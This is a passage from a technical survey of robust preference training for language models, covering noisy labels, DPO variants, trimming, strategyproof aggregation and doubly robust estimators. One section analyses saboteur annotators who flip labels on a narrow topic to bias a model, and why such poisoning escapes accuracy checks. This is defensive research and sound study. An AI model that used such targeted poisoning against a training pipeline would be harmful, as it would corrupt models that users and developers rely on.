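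Kim and colleagues took probabilities from a reward model, mixed each one with its opposite, and trained a small language model, Phi-3-mini, on the results. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | No noise | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
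| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The DPO-PRO paper states that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level, but both DPO and Dr. DPO did better when 30% of the labels were flipped. At 60%, most of the labels are wrong, so a method that learns less from them is harmed less. That is a real advantage only if the trainer has no better way to handle a dataset whose labels are mostly wrong.

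In a second task, a language model wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers should receive calls from a health programme in India. With 30% of labels flipped, an AI judge preferred the outcome from DPO-PRO to the one in the training data 63.9% of the time, compared with 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 45.0% for DPO. Without flips the order was reversed, with DPO at 55.0%, Dr. DPO at 40.0% and DPO-PRO at 35.3%. Both robust methods did much better with corrupted labels than with clean ones, which makes the evaluation look unreliable, as with Wu and colleagues' win rates.

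### When the chance of an error depends on the pair

Robust DPO uses one flip rate for the whole dataset, but people make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of comparisons on everyday questions and 35% on technical ones, with equal numbers of each, so the average is 20%. If the true reward gap between the two answers is 1 in both groups, correcting with the average gives an estimated gap of 1.7 for the everyday pairs and 0.5 for the technical ones. The model will then put too much weight on whatever makes everyday answers good.

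The trainer can easily put a separate rate $\varepsilon_i$ into the corrected loss for each pair, but finding those rates is difficult. The trainer could predict them from features of the comparison, and *When Human Preferences Flip* studies this kind of dependence. R3M can also give each pair its own perturbation, but it assumes that few pairs need one.

A flexible model of label errors can treat real preferences as errors. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 62% of the time. The longer answer's reward could be higher by 0.5, with no labels flipped, or the shorter answer's reward could be higher by 2, with 66% of labels flipped. Both explanations predict the same labels, and if length may influence both the reward and the flip rate, more data of the same kind won't show which is right. Requiring every flip rate to be below one half would rule out the second explanation even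 if it were true, as it may be when most annotators share a bias towards length.

A trainer could estimate the flip rates from outside evidence, for example by asking experts to check 200 technical pairs and counting the wrong labels. If the true rate is 35%, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In the example, where the true gap is 1, an assumed rate of 32% would give a gap of 0.8, and one of 38% would give 1.3. The correction is this sensitive because it divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is only 0.3 at a flip rate of 35%. When nearly half the labels for a kind of comparison are wrong, the money is probably better spent on new labels from people who know the subject.

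## Guarding against annotators who mislabel on purpose

The corrections in the previous section work best when wrong labels are scattered at random. A saboteur, such as the contractor in the first section who wants to promote one company, will mislabel the comparisons that affect their goal. If 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons concern that company, flipping 1% of all labels at random would spoil about one of those 100, while a saboteur who can flip 1% of the labels could spoil all of them.

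In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues define the threat as an attacker who inspects a finished dataset of $n$ comparisons and changes up to $\varepsilon n$ of them in any way, including reversing labels, altering the responses, or both. $\varepsilon$ is the maximum share of comparisons changed, not the probability that any one label flips.

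### Why there has to be a limit

If an attacker changed at most 10 of the labels on the pair where 73 of 100 annotators chose response A, the honest count for A was between 63 and 83, and the true reward gap could be anything from 0.5 to 1.6. Collecting 10,000 labels would not narrow that range if the attacker could still change a tenth of them. An attacker who can change 23 labels in 100 could have produced this result from a tie, and one who can change more could have produced it from a majority for B. Changing the loss function cannot help, because the data would be identical in all these cases.

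A low limit on the share of corrupted labels in the whole dataset does not protect a small topic. If 2% of comparisons concern a particular company, an attacker who can corrupt 1% of all labels can corrupt half of those about the company. The trainer therefore needs either a limit that holds within each topic or some trusted labels on that topic. Assigning comparisons to annotators at random helps enforce a limit within each topic, because a saboteur who supplies 1% of all labels then supplies about 1% of those on any large topic. Letting annotators choose their own prompts removes this protection.

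### Keeping the comparisons that fit best

Mandal and colleagues fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. They look for the reward and the subset $S$ of comparisons that together make the retained labels most probable:

$$\max_r\;\max_{S:\,|S|=(1-\varepsilon)n}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Checking every subset would take far too long, so the algorithm ranks the comparisons by how well the current reward predicts their labels, keeps the best-fitting $1-\varepsilon$ share, and refits the reward to those. It repeats these steps until the likelihood barely improves.

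Suppose one point of accuracy is worth 1 in reward. In 900 comparisons the two answers differ by one point, and annotators choose the more accurate answer 658 times, or 73%. In another 100 the answers differ by five points, and an attacker marked the less accurate one as better every time. The standard fit gives a point of accuracy a reward of −0.05, so changing a tenth of the labels has reversed the sign of the reward for accuracy. Dropping the attacker's 100 labels restores the value of 1.0, and no other subset of 900 labels has a higher likelihood.

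The alternating procedure may still miss that subset. It starts from a reward of zero, where all labels look equally plausible, so the first selection is arbitrary. If that selection is a representative 90% of the labels, the first fit is again −0.05. The 100 worst-fitting labels are then honest ones, and dropping them moves the estimate to −0.11, where it stays. From any positive starting value, the procedure drops the attacker's labels and reaches 1.0, so a few trusted labels could be enough to prevent this failure. Mandal and colleagues also filter out comparisons with extreme features before fitting, which might prevent it here too.

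Like the filters in the previous section, trimming inflates the reward gap when nobody has cheated. If 100 honest labels split 73 to 27, dropping the 10 worst-fitting leaves 73 against 17 and raises the fitted gap from 1.0 to $\log(73/17)=1.46$. A trainer who sets $\varepsilon$ at 10% as a precaution inflates the gap this way on every such pair.

On a single pair, trimming can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. If 10 of the 73 votes for A were false, the honest split was 63 to 37 and the true gap is 0.53. The untrimmed estimate of 1.0 is closer to the true gap than the trimmed estimate of 1.46. Trimming helps when false labels conflict with the rest of the data, as in the accuracy example.

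### What the guarantees promise

After fitting the reward, Mandal and colleagues train a policy with a method that also tolerates corrupted data, since the attacker may have altered the responses as well as the labels. They handle data that cover some features poorly by keeping every reward function that fits almost as well as the best one and looking for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them.

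Their theorems bound how far the policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. The bound depends on what the comparisons cover. The last two columns leave out all constants, so only the change from one column to the next is meaningful.

| What the data must cover | Growth of the bound | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which features can vary | $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$ | 0.09 | 0.002 |
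| The average features of the best policy | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Directions in which the best policy differs from a comparison policy | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

All three bounds assume a very large dataset, so they describe only the damage that more data of the same kind would not repair. The first is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which extends the problem to several interacting agents, notes that proportional dependence is the best possible in related settings without preference labels.

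The first theorem requires the coverage constant $\xi$, which measures variation in the least-covered direction, to be at least $5\varepsilon$. If two responses differ in some feature in only 2% of comparisons, by one unit each time, $\xi$ is at most 0.02 and the theorem tolerates at most 0.4% corruption. This is the small-topic problem again. Variation also has to be spread across all the features. With feature vectors no longer than 1 and the 4,096 features of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, $\xi$ cannot exceed $4/4096$, or about 0.001, so the theorem allows an attacker to change at most two comparisons in 10,000.

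Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in known features. They report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work. The trainer must also supply $\varepsilon$. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, similarly requires the trainer to choose in advance how many preferences may be false. If at most one of three may be false, for example, the method keeps any policy consistent with at least two of them.

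### Limiting a label's influence before it arrives

Trimming depends on whether a label agrees with the model. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead set each label's weight before the annotator gives the label. In their setting, a system acts in $K$ episodes, and after each one an annotator compares what the system did with a fixed reference. An attacker sees each honest answer and can reverse up to $C$ of them.

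The algorithm computes a score $u$ for how unfamiliar the comparison's features are, given the data so far, and assigns the weight

$$w=\min\{1,\;\chi/u\},$$

where $\chi$ is a fixed threshold. With $\chi=0.1$, a familiar comparison with $u=0.05$ gets full weight and an unfamiliar one with $u=0.5$ gets a weight of 0.2. A false label does most damage where there is little other evidence, and this rule caps the damage from any one label. All $C$ flips together can add at most $\chi C$ to the margin of error around the reward. Honest dissenters lose no weight for dissenting. The price on clean data is slower learning about rare kinds of comparison.

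Ni and Lai's system cares about bad outcomes, not the average. It maximizes conditional value-at-risk, the average reward in the worst $\alpha$ share of cases. With $\alpha=0.2$, that is the worst fifth. Leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms, they bound the regret, meaning the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes, by

$$\frac d\kappa\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

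where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the preference curve over the rewards that can occur. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels, and the second is the cost of the flips. Going from the ordinary average ($\alpha=1$) to the worst fifth multiplies the first by 2.2 and the second by 5. Flips matter more here because errors about a few disastrous outcomes can dominate the objective. Per episode, the first term shrinks as $K$ grows, but the second does not if the attacker can always reverse the same share of labels.

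The experiment used a simulated problem with nine possible controllers and four final outcomes. With 20 flips in 6,000 episodes and known dynamics, the weighted version had an average regret of about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,370 to 5,500 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all labels equally. A third version, which ignored the possibility of corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the weighted one because it explored less cautiously. But its margin of error was unreliable. With 80 flips, the true reward fell outside it at some point in all ten runs. The guarantee therefore reduces performance, and it holds only if $C$ is at least as large as the real number of flips.

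### Several imperfect sources

Asking more people helps guard against deliberate mislabelling only if their errors are small or unrelated. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) work out how much it can help in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each of $K$ episodes, $M$ sources, which can be annotators, experts or reward models, label the same comparison. Each source's probability of preferring the system's behaviour may differ from an ideal judge's, but for each source these differences add up to at most $\omega$ over all episodes.

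When the system's dynamics are known, their algorithm has regret of order

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega,$$

up to logarithmic factors and the number of features. They measure regret by how often an ideal judge would prefer the system's behaviour to the reference. With 10,000 episodes and 25 sources, the first term is 20. Quadrupling the number of sources halves it to 10 but leaves $\omega$ unchanged.

They argue that no algorithm can avoid the $\omega$ term. Suppose an ideal judge would prefer one of two responses to the reference 51% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every source labels both comparisons at random. Each source is off by at most 0.01 per episode, so $\omega=100$ is enough to permit this over 10,000 episodes. Because the labels don't indicate which response is better, any algorithm picks the worse one half the time on average over the two possibilities, for a total regret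 of 50. If the deviation per episode stays fixed, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$, and no method can guarantee that its average regret will shrink to zero.

Adding sources stops helping much once $\omega$ exceeds $\sqrt{K/M}$. In the example with 25 sources, that happens when each source is off by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary biases are far larger. In the first section's example of length bias, annotators chose the longer answer 62% of the time, while an ideal judge would have chosen it 43%.

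Shi and colleagues also show that the regret of a standard optimistic algorithm can reach the order of $\omega\sqrt K$ if it pools all labels and treats them as unbiased. With $K=10{,}000$ and $\omega=10$, that is 1,000, compared with 30 for their method with 25 sources, again ignoring constants. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to episodes with high uncertainty, much as Ni and Lai do. It needs an upper limit on $\omega$, and the guarantee may fail if the real value is higher. The paper contains no experiments, and it treats every departure from the ideal judge as an error, including real differences in values.

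### Annotators who misreport to get their way

An annotator may mislabel on purpose just to make the model suit him, without wishing any harm. Suppose one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, and response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators label honestly, A has the higher total reward, 1.0 against 0.75. If the first annotator labels as though he disliked warmth as much as he likes brevity, the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The system then chooses B, which raises the first annotator's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

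The example comes from Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), who use it in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to show that a method that maximizes average reward is not strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can gain by misreporting. The same is true of MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group. In the worst case, a single annotator can destroy almost all the value of the policy that maximizes average reward, by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

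A learning method is strategyproof if annotators can never gain by mislabeling. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward, where $k$ is the number of annotators. They rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result that any voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. With ten annotators, a rule that follows one of them may please that one and give the other nine no reward.

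They therefore settle for a rule that leaves annotators little to gain by lying. It fits a separate reward to each annotator's labels, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses a policy that does well under the least favourable medians the data allow. Suppose five annotators give weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to brevity. If one of the two at 1.0 reports −10 instead, the mean drops from 0.96 to −1.24, but the median drops only from 1.0 to 0.9.

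An annotator does not benefit from exaggerating under this rule. If his true weight is above the median, claiming a higher one does not raise the median, and claiming one below the median would move it away from what he wants. Errors in the fitted rewards leave some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per annotator.

The guarantee assumes that a policy can combine average feature values freely, for example by being both very brief and very warm. The two responses above violate this assumption, because B gains brevity by giving up warmth. The proof also relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of annotators grows, which may not happen when preferences are lopsided. In the earlier example, where 60% prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 6, the median favours A but the mean favours B.

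The method also needs many labels from each person. One term in its error bound is $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator. Ignoring constants, with $k = 10$ annotators and $d = 8$ features, each annotator would need to make 80,000 comparisons to bring that term down to 0.1. PRISM has about 28 per person. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems for linear rewards but report no experiments.

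Payment rules can also give annotators a reason to be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite three papers on such rules, which often extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. This mechanism charges each participant for the loss that their report causes the others. In the brevity example, the first annotator's lie causes the second a loss of 0.5, so the first would pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. If he is honest, he pays nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Annotators expect to earn money from labelling, and a company that stands to profit from a biased assistant could cover the charge.

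### What has reached language models

| Defence | What the trainer must supply | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed likelihood | Ceiling on the share of changed comparisons | Simulated grid world |
| Ni and Lai's weighting | Ceiling on the number of flips | Small simulated decision problem |
| Shi and colleagues' weighting | Ceiling on each source's total deviation | Theorems only |
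| Median of annotators' rewards | Many labels from each identified annotator | Theorems only |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Number of comparisons to trim | Language-model preference data |

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), in the last row, applies trimming to DPO. Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the greatest impact on training and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps all comparisons but gives less weight to those with high impact. The evaluation used three preference datasets, including HH and UltraFeedback. The paper proves bounds on how far the model's parameters and policy can deviate, provided that training stays close to the reference model. This guarantee is weaker than recovering the right reward. High impact also doesn't prove that a label is false, since a rare but honest comparison can have it too.

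A trainer may not notice that a defence is needed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping 10% of the labels in HH lowered reward model accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although the average reward gap shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. A targeted attack could be even harder to notice. If a saboteur controls the 100 comparisons about one company in a dataset of 10,000, a model that gets all comparisons about that company wrong loses at most 1 percentage point of accuracy on a test set with the same mix of topics. Its accuracy would be zero on a separate set of trusted comparisons about the company.

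## Doubly robust correction: combining two models so that only one need be right

Suppose doctors give a drug to some patients but not others, and a statistician wants to know how well it works. If the doctors favoured healthier patients, a plain comparison of the two groups would be misleading. The statistician could instead model each patient's outcome with and without the drug, or model how the doctors chose whom to treat and use that to decide which patients need extra weight. Each approach fails if its model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator, an idea from the 1990s, combines the two models and gives the right answer with enough data if either model is right.

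Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply this correction to preference data, with the response in place of the drug and the annotator's label in place of the outcome. Earlier sections dealt with faulty labels, but the trainer's models of the data can be wrong even when the labels are sound. People may not choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and a trainer using someone else's dataset may not know exactly which policy produced the responses.

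### Two estimates of the same number

Xu and colleagues judge a policy $\pi$ by its total preference, the chance that a person prefers its response to one from the reference policy:

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g(y,y')\big],$$

where $g(y,y')$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. A policy no better than the reference policy scores 0.5. This definition needs no rewards, so it doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. It is the Borda count from the section on disagreement, averaged over the policy's responses, so it ignores how strongly people feel.

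Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B equally often, people prefer A to B 70% of the time, and the new policy always gives A. Half the time the reference policy also gives A, so the new policy's response is preferred with probability 0.5. The other half of the time the reference policy gives B, and the new policy's response is preferred with probability 0.7. The total preference for the new policy over the reference policy is therefore $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.7=0.60$.

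To compute the direct estimate, the trainer samples responses from the new policy and uses a fitted preference model $\hat g$ to predict how often they would beat the responses in the dataset. The estimate is 0.60 if $\hat g$ is accurate and 0.50 if $\hat g$ predicts 0.5 for every pair.

The reweighting estimate uses the labels themselves and needs no preference model. It weights each response by how much more often the new policy produces it than the reference policy does, $w(y)=\pi(y)/\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. With $Z=1$ if the annotator chose $y_1$ and $Z=0$ otherwise, the estimate is the average over the dataset of

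$$\tfrac12\big[w(y_1)\,Z+w(y_2)\,(1-Z)\big].$$

In the example, A has a weight of $1/0.5=2$ and B a weight of 0. A quarter of the pairs contain A twice and contribute 1 each. Half the pairs contain both responses and contribute 0.7 on average. The remaining pairs contain B twice and contribute nothing, so the total is again 0.60. But if the trainer wrongly believes that the reference policy produces A 80% of the time, A's weight falls to 1.25 and the estimate to 0.375.

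The combined estimate starts from the direct one and uses reweighting only to correct it. It averages

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big]\big[Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big].$$

The last bracket is the residual, the difference between the label and the model's prediction. If the weights are right but $\hat g$ always predicts 0.5, people choose A on mixed pairs 20 percentage points more often than predicted, so each mixed pair adds 0.2 on average. Mixed pairs make up half the data, so the correction raises the estimate by 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.60. If $\hat g$ is right but the weights are wrong, the residuals average zero on every kind of pair. The correction then averages zero whatever the weights are, and the estimate stays at 0.60.

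### Why the error is a product

If both models are wrong, with $\hat g$ at 0.5 and the reference policy assumed to choose A 80% of the time, the correction shrinks to 0.0625 and the combined estimate is 0.5625. The direct estimate was too low by 0.10. Using a weight of 1.25 instead of 2 leaves 37.5% of that error, or 0.0375, uncorrected.

The same thing happens in general. The direct estimate's error is the average of $\hat g-g$ over the dataset under the true weights. The correction subtracts that average under the estimated weights. If $\delta(y)$ is the error in the weight of response $y$, what remains is

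$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\delta(y_1)-\delta(y_2)\big)\big(g(y_1,y_2)-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big],$$

which is zero if either the weights or the preference model is exactly right.

A product of two errors is small only when both are modest. If the trainer believed the reference policy produces A just 20% of the time, A's weight would be 5. The combined estimate would then be 0.75, which is further from 0.60 than the direct estimate of 0.50.

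The calculation also assumes that $\hat g$ treats the two positions alike, so that $\hat g(y,y')$ and $\hat g(y',y)$ add up to 1. If $\hat g$ instead gives the first response a 55% chance whichever response that is, the combined estimate in the example is 0.65 even with a perfect reference policy, because the residuals do not show a position bias that affects both orders equally. AI judges often favour the first answer, so a trainer who uses one as $\hat g$ should ask it about both orders and average.

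### Right models of wrong labels

Suppose 20% of the labels in the example are flipped at random. A then wins $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=62\%$ of the labels on mixed pairs. A preference model that perfectly fits the observed data predicts 62%, so its residuals average zero, and the estimator converges to $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.62=0.56$ even if the reference policy is also exactly right. Double robustness protects against a wrong model of the labels but can't detect errors in the labels themselves.

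Uniform flips do at least keep policies in the right order. If every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, a policy with a true score of $p$ gets

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p,$$

which rises with $p$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. A trainer who knows the rate can invert this formula, as in the earlier section on wrong labels, and recover $(0.56-0.2)/0.6=0.60$. Without the inversion, the differences between policies shrink to 60% of their true size, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy counts for more. Training behaves as if $\tau$ were $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, times as large.

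The ranking of two policies can change if the flip rate depends on the topic. Suppose half the prompts are technical and half are everyday. People prefer the first policy to the reference policy 90% of the time on technical prompts and 50% on everyday ones, while for the second policy the figures are 50% and 80%. The true scores are the averages, 0.70 and 0.65. If annotators mislabel 35% of technical comparisons and 5% of everyday ones, the estimated scores become 0.56 and 0.635, which wrongly ranks the second policy higher.

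A bias shared by annotators can reverse the ranking of two answers to the same prompt. In the first section's length example, people would choose the longer answer 43% of the time on its merits but choose it 62% of the time. If the reference policy gives the short and the long answer equally often, a policy that always gives the long one should score 0.46 but scores 0.56. An annotator's bias can also change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labels that shift systematically as working conditions change the annotator's state. For instance, if tired annotators favour short answers, the labels from the end of each shift will be biased towards short answers.

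### Training a policy on the combined estimate

To train a language model, Xu and colleagues maximize the combined estimate minus the usual penalty for distance from the reference policy. They call this doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit the preference model. If the reference policy is unknown, approximate it by training a language model on the responses in the dataset.
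2. Add a mirrored copy of each comparison, with the responses swapped and the label reversed.
3. For each comparison, sample a few new responses $y^*$ from the current policy and predict how often each would beat $y_2$.
4. Compute the residual on the labelled pair, multiply it by the weight of $y_1$, and clip that weight so that it stays within fixed limits.
5. Take a gradient step on the loss below, then repeat with the updated policy.

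$$-\tfrac12\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y^*}\big[\hat g(y^*,y_2)\log\pi(y^*)\big]+c\,\log\pi(y_1)\Big\}+\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y^*}\big[k-1-\log k\big]$$

Here $c=\mathrm{clip}(w(y_1))\,[Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)]$ and $k=\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*)/\pi(y^*)$. The algorithm holds $c$ constant during each step. The penalty is zero when the two policies agree on $y^*$. If the policy has doubled the probability of $y^*$, the penalty is $0.5-1-\log0.5=0.19$. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.04 and reported a clipping range of 0.04 to 2.5. They sampled three responses per prompt for summaries and two for dialogue.

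The factor $c$ shows how a wrong label affects DRPO. If $\hat g$ gives $y_1$ a 95% chance of being preferred and $y_1$ has a weight of 2, a label for $y_1$ yields $c=0.1$ and a label against it yields $c=-1.9$. As in DPO, labels that contradict the model have the most influence.

Clipping is necessary because the weights can become enormous. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If the policy makes each of 100 fragments 5% more likely than the reference policy does, the weight of the whole response is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130. Clipping steadies training but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time. A policy that always gives A then has a true score of 0.68, and A's weight should be 10. If $\hat g$ is stuck at 0.5 and the weight is capped at 2.5, the estimate is about 0.54, even though the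 trainer knows the reference policy exactly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that large differences between the two policies remain a problem.

### What the theorems promise

Write $e_g$ for the typical error of the preference model and $e_w$ for the typical relative error of the reference policy. Xu and colleagues prove that with $n$ comparisons the mean squared error of the combined estimate is the smallest any well-behaved estimator can achieve, plus terms of order

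$$\frac{e_g+e_w}{n}+e_g^2\,e_w^2.$$

More data removes the fraction but not the product. The proof requires that $w(y)$ stay below a fixed limit and that the trainer either fit the two models on separate data or split the dataset so that neither model scores comparisons it was fitted on.

The trained policy's total preference falls short of that of the best policy of the same kind by at most order $\tau+\sqrt{v/n}+v/n+e_g e_w$, where $v$ measures how flexible the policy is. If Bradley–Terry also holds, we can compare methods by their shortfall in reward. For proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training on a separate reward model, the bound contains the reward model's error $e_r$. For DPO it contains $e_w$, and for DRPO the product $e_r e_w$. If both errors are 0.1, these terms are 0.1 for PPO and DPO and 0.01 for DRPO, ignoring constants.

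The constants may be large. The best policy in this comparison always gives the highest-reward response, so its weight is one divided by the reference policy's probability of producing that response. If the reference policy produces it once in a million attempts, the weight is a million. The bounds are informative only if the reference policy already produces very good responses fairly often.

### How DRPO performed

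Xu and colleagues first tested the estimate alone, on IMDb film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, so the researchers could deliberately make either model wrong. The wrong preference model returned random numbers, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before it was trained on reviews. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) with a 7-billion-parameter model.

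| Which model is right | 500 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Preference model only | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Reference policy only | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.51 | 0.21 |

Having one right model clearly helps, but only one of the two middle rows matches the theorem's prediction. The error keeps falling when only the preference model is right. When only the reference policy is right, the error should also approach zero, but it barely changes between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons and seems to level off at about 0.13. The researchers capped the weights at 100 in that test, which may explain the remaining error.

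They then trained language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries, and on the dialogue dataset HH, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results. On TL;DR, where the available reference policy came from a filtered version of the data, DRPO beat every other method tested. It won 65.0% of comparisons with robust DPO, 63.5% with label smoothing, 72.5% with Dr. DPO and 57.5% with ORPO, which needs no reference policy. All the published figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each and a margin of error of up to 7 points.

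The judge's verdicts are also open to question. It was instructed to favour shorter summaries, and in one published sample it preferred a DRPO summary that misstates who sent the emails the post is about.

On HH, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly tied with DPO. With a more general preference model that allows cycles, it did better than both. On AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts go beyond the training data, it had little advantage. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each method's answers to those of the model before preference training. It includes VRPO, a related method described below.

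| Method, trained on HH | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Robust DPO | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| DRPO | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| VRPO | 93.8% | 93.0% |

Dr. DPO, which only changes the loss to give implausible labels less weight, beat DRPO by about 6 points. Xu and colleagues think HH contains label noise that their preference model does not represent, and expect a noise-aware model to help. That is plausible, since a doubly robust estimator uses the labels as recorded.

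### The same correction for a simpler model

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, a team that overlaps with Xu and colleagues) uses the same components for a different purpose. Its method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), trains an ordinary reward model or DPO policy and adds a more flexible auxiliary preference model to reduce the variance of the fit.

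Let $\ell(y_1,y_2,Z)$ be the usual loss on a comparison and $\bar\ell(y_1,y_2)$ the loss the auxiliary model expects on that pair, averaged over the two possible labels. VRPO minimizes the average of

$$\ell(y_1,y_2,Z)-\bar\ell(y_1,y_2)+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell(y,y')\big].$$

The trainer can generate as many fresh pairs as it needs for the last term, because nobody has to label them. If the reference policy is right, the two added terms cancel on average, but they remove some of the random variation caused by which pairs happen to be in the dataset. In the example with A and B, suppose the current reward gap is 1, so the expected loss is 0.613 on mixed pairs and 0.693 on identical ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.653. If 60 of 100 pairs happen to be mixed, the ordinary loss averages 0.645, and the correction restores it to 0.653.

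When the simple model is right, the correction changes little. The expected gradient at the true parameters is zero on every pair, so it doesn't matter which pairs the dataset contains. Ye and colleagues prove that when the simple model is wrong, the correction reduces the variance of the fitted parameters, provided the auxiliary model is accurate enough. But VRPO then converges to the same wrong parameters as the ordinary fit. It is doubly robust, meaning that it finds the true parameters if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is right, but only when the simple model can represent the truth.

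On HH, GPT preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on how randomly the models sampled their responses. It preferred them to Dr. DPO's 53% to 64% of the time. On TL;DR, with an inexact reference policy, VRPO still won, but by less. On AlpacaEval 2, it led Dr. DPO by 2.9 points, or 0.8 after correcting for length, which could be due to chance on a benchmark of 805 prompts.

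Lower variance probably does not explain VRPO's large win over DPO, because HH is large enough that scatter from the choice of pairs should already be small. VRPO also trains on fresh responses scored by a more flexible preference model, which could improve a policy by itself. Ye and colleagues ruled out their different loss function as the explanation, since DPO with that loss did worse than standard DPO. They did not compare VRPO with a model trained only on the auxiliary model's predictions, which would separate the other two explanations.

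### An earlier method for ratings

Doubly robust training of language models began with ratings rather than comparisons. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) starts from datasets in which each reader scores one text, for example on how hateful it is. The paper addresses the bias that arises when readers choose what they read. Suppose 90% of people would rate a hateful post 1 out of 5 and the other 10%, who like such posts, would rate it 5, for an average of 1.4. If that 10% make up half of the post's readers, the observed average is 3.0.

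Crowdsourcing platforms can avoid this by assigning texts to readers at random. Let $q(t)$ be the probability that the experiment shows text $t$, $Y$ the rating and $m(t)$ a model's prediction of that rating. The doubly robust value of a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim q}\Big[\frac{\pi(t)}{q(t)}\big(Y-m(t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\big[m(t)\big].$$

Lin and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if either $q$ or $m$ is right. In a randomized experiment the researchers know $q$, so they can train $m$ on larger datasets in which readers chose their own texts, then use the randomized ratings to correct its bias. The estimate also varies less than one from reweighting alone, as long as $m$ has some predictive power and the trainer samples many more texts than people have rated.

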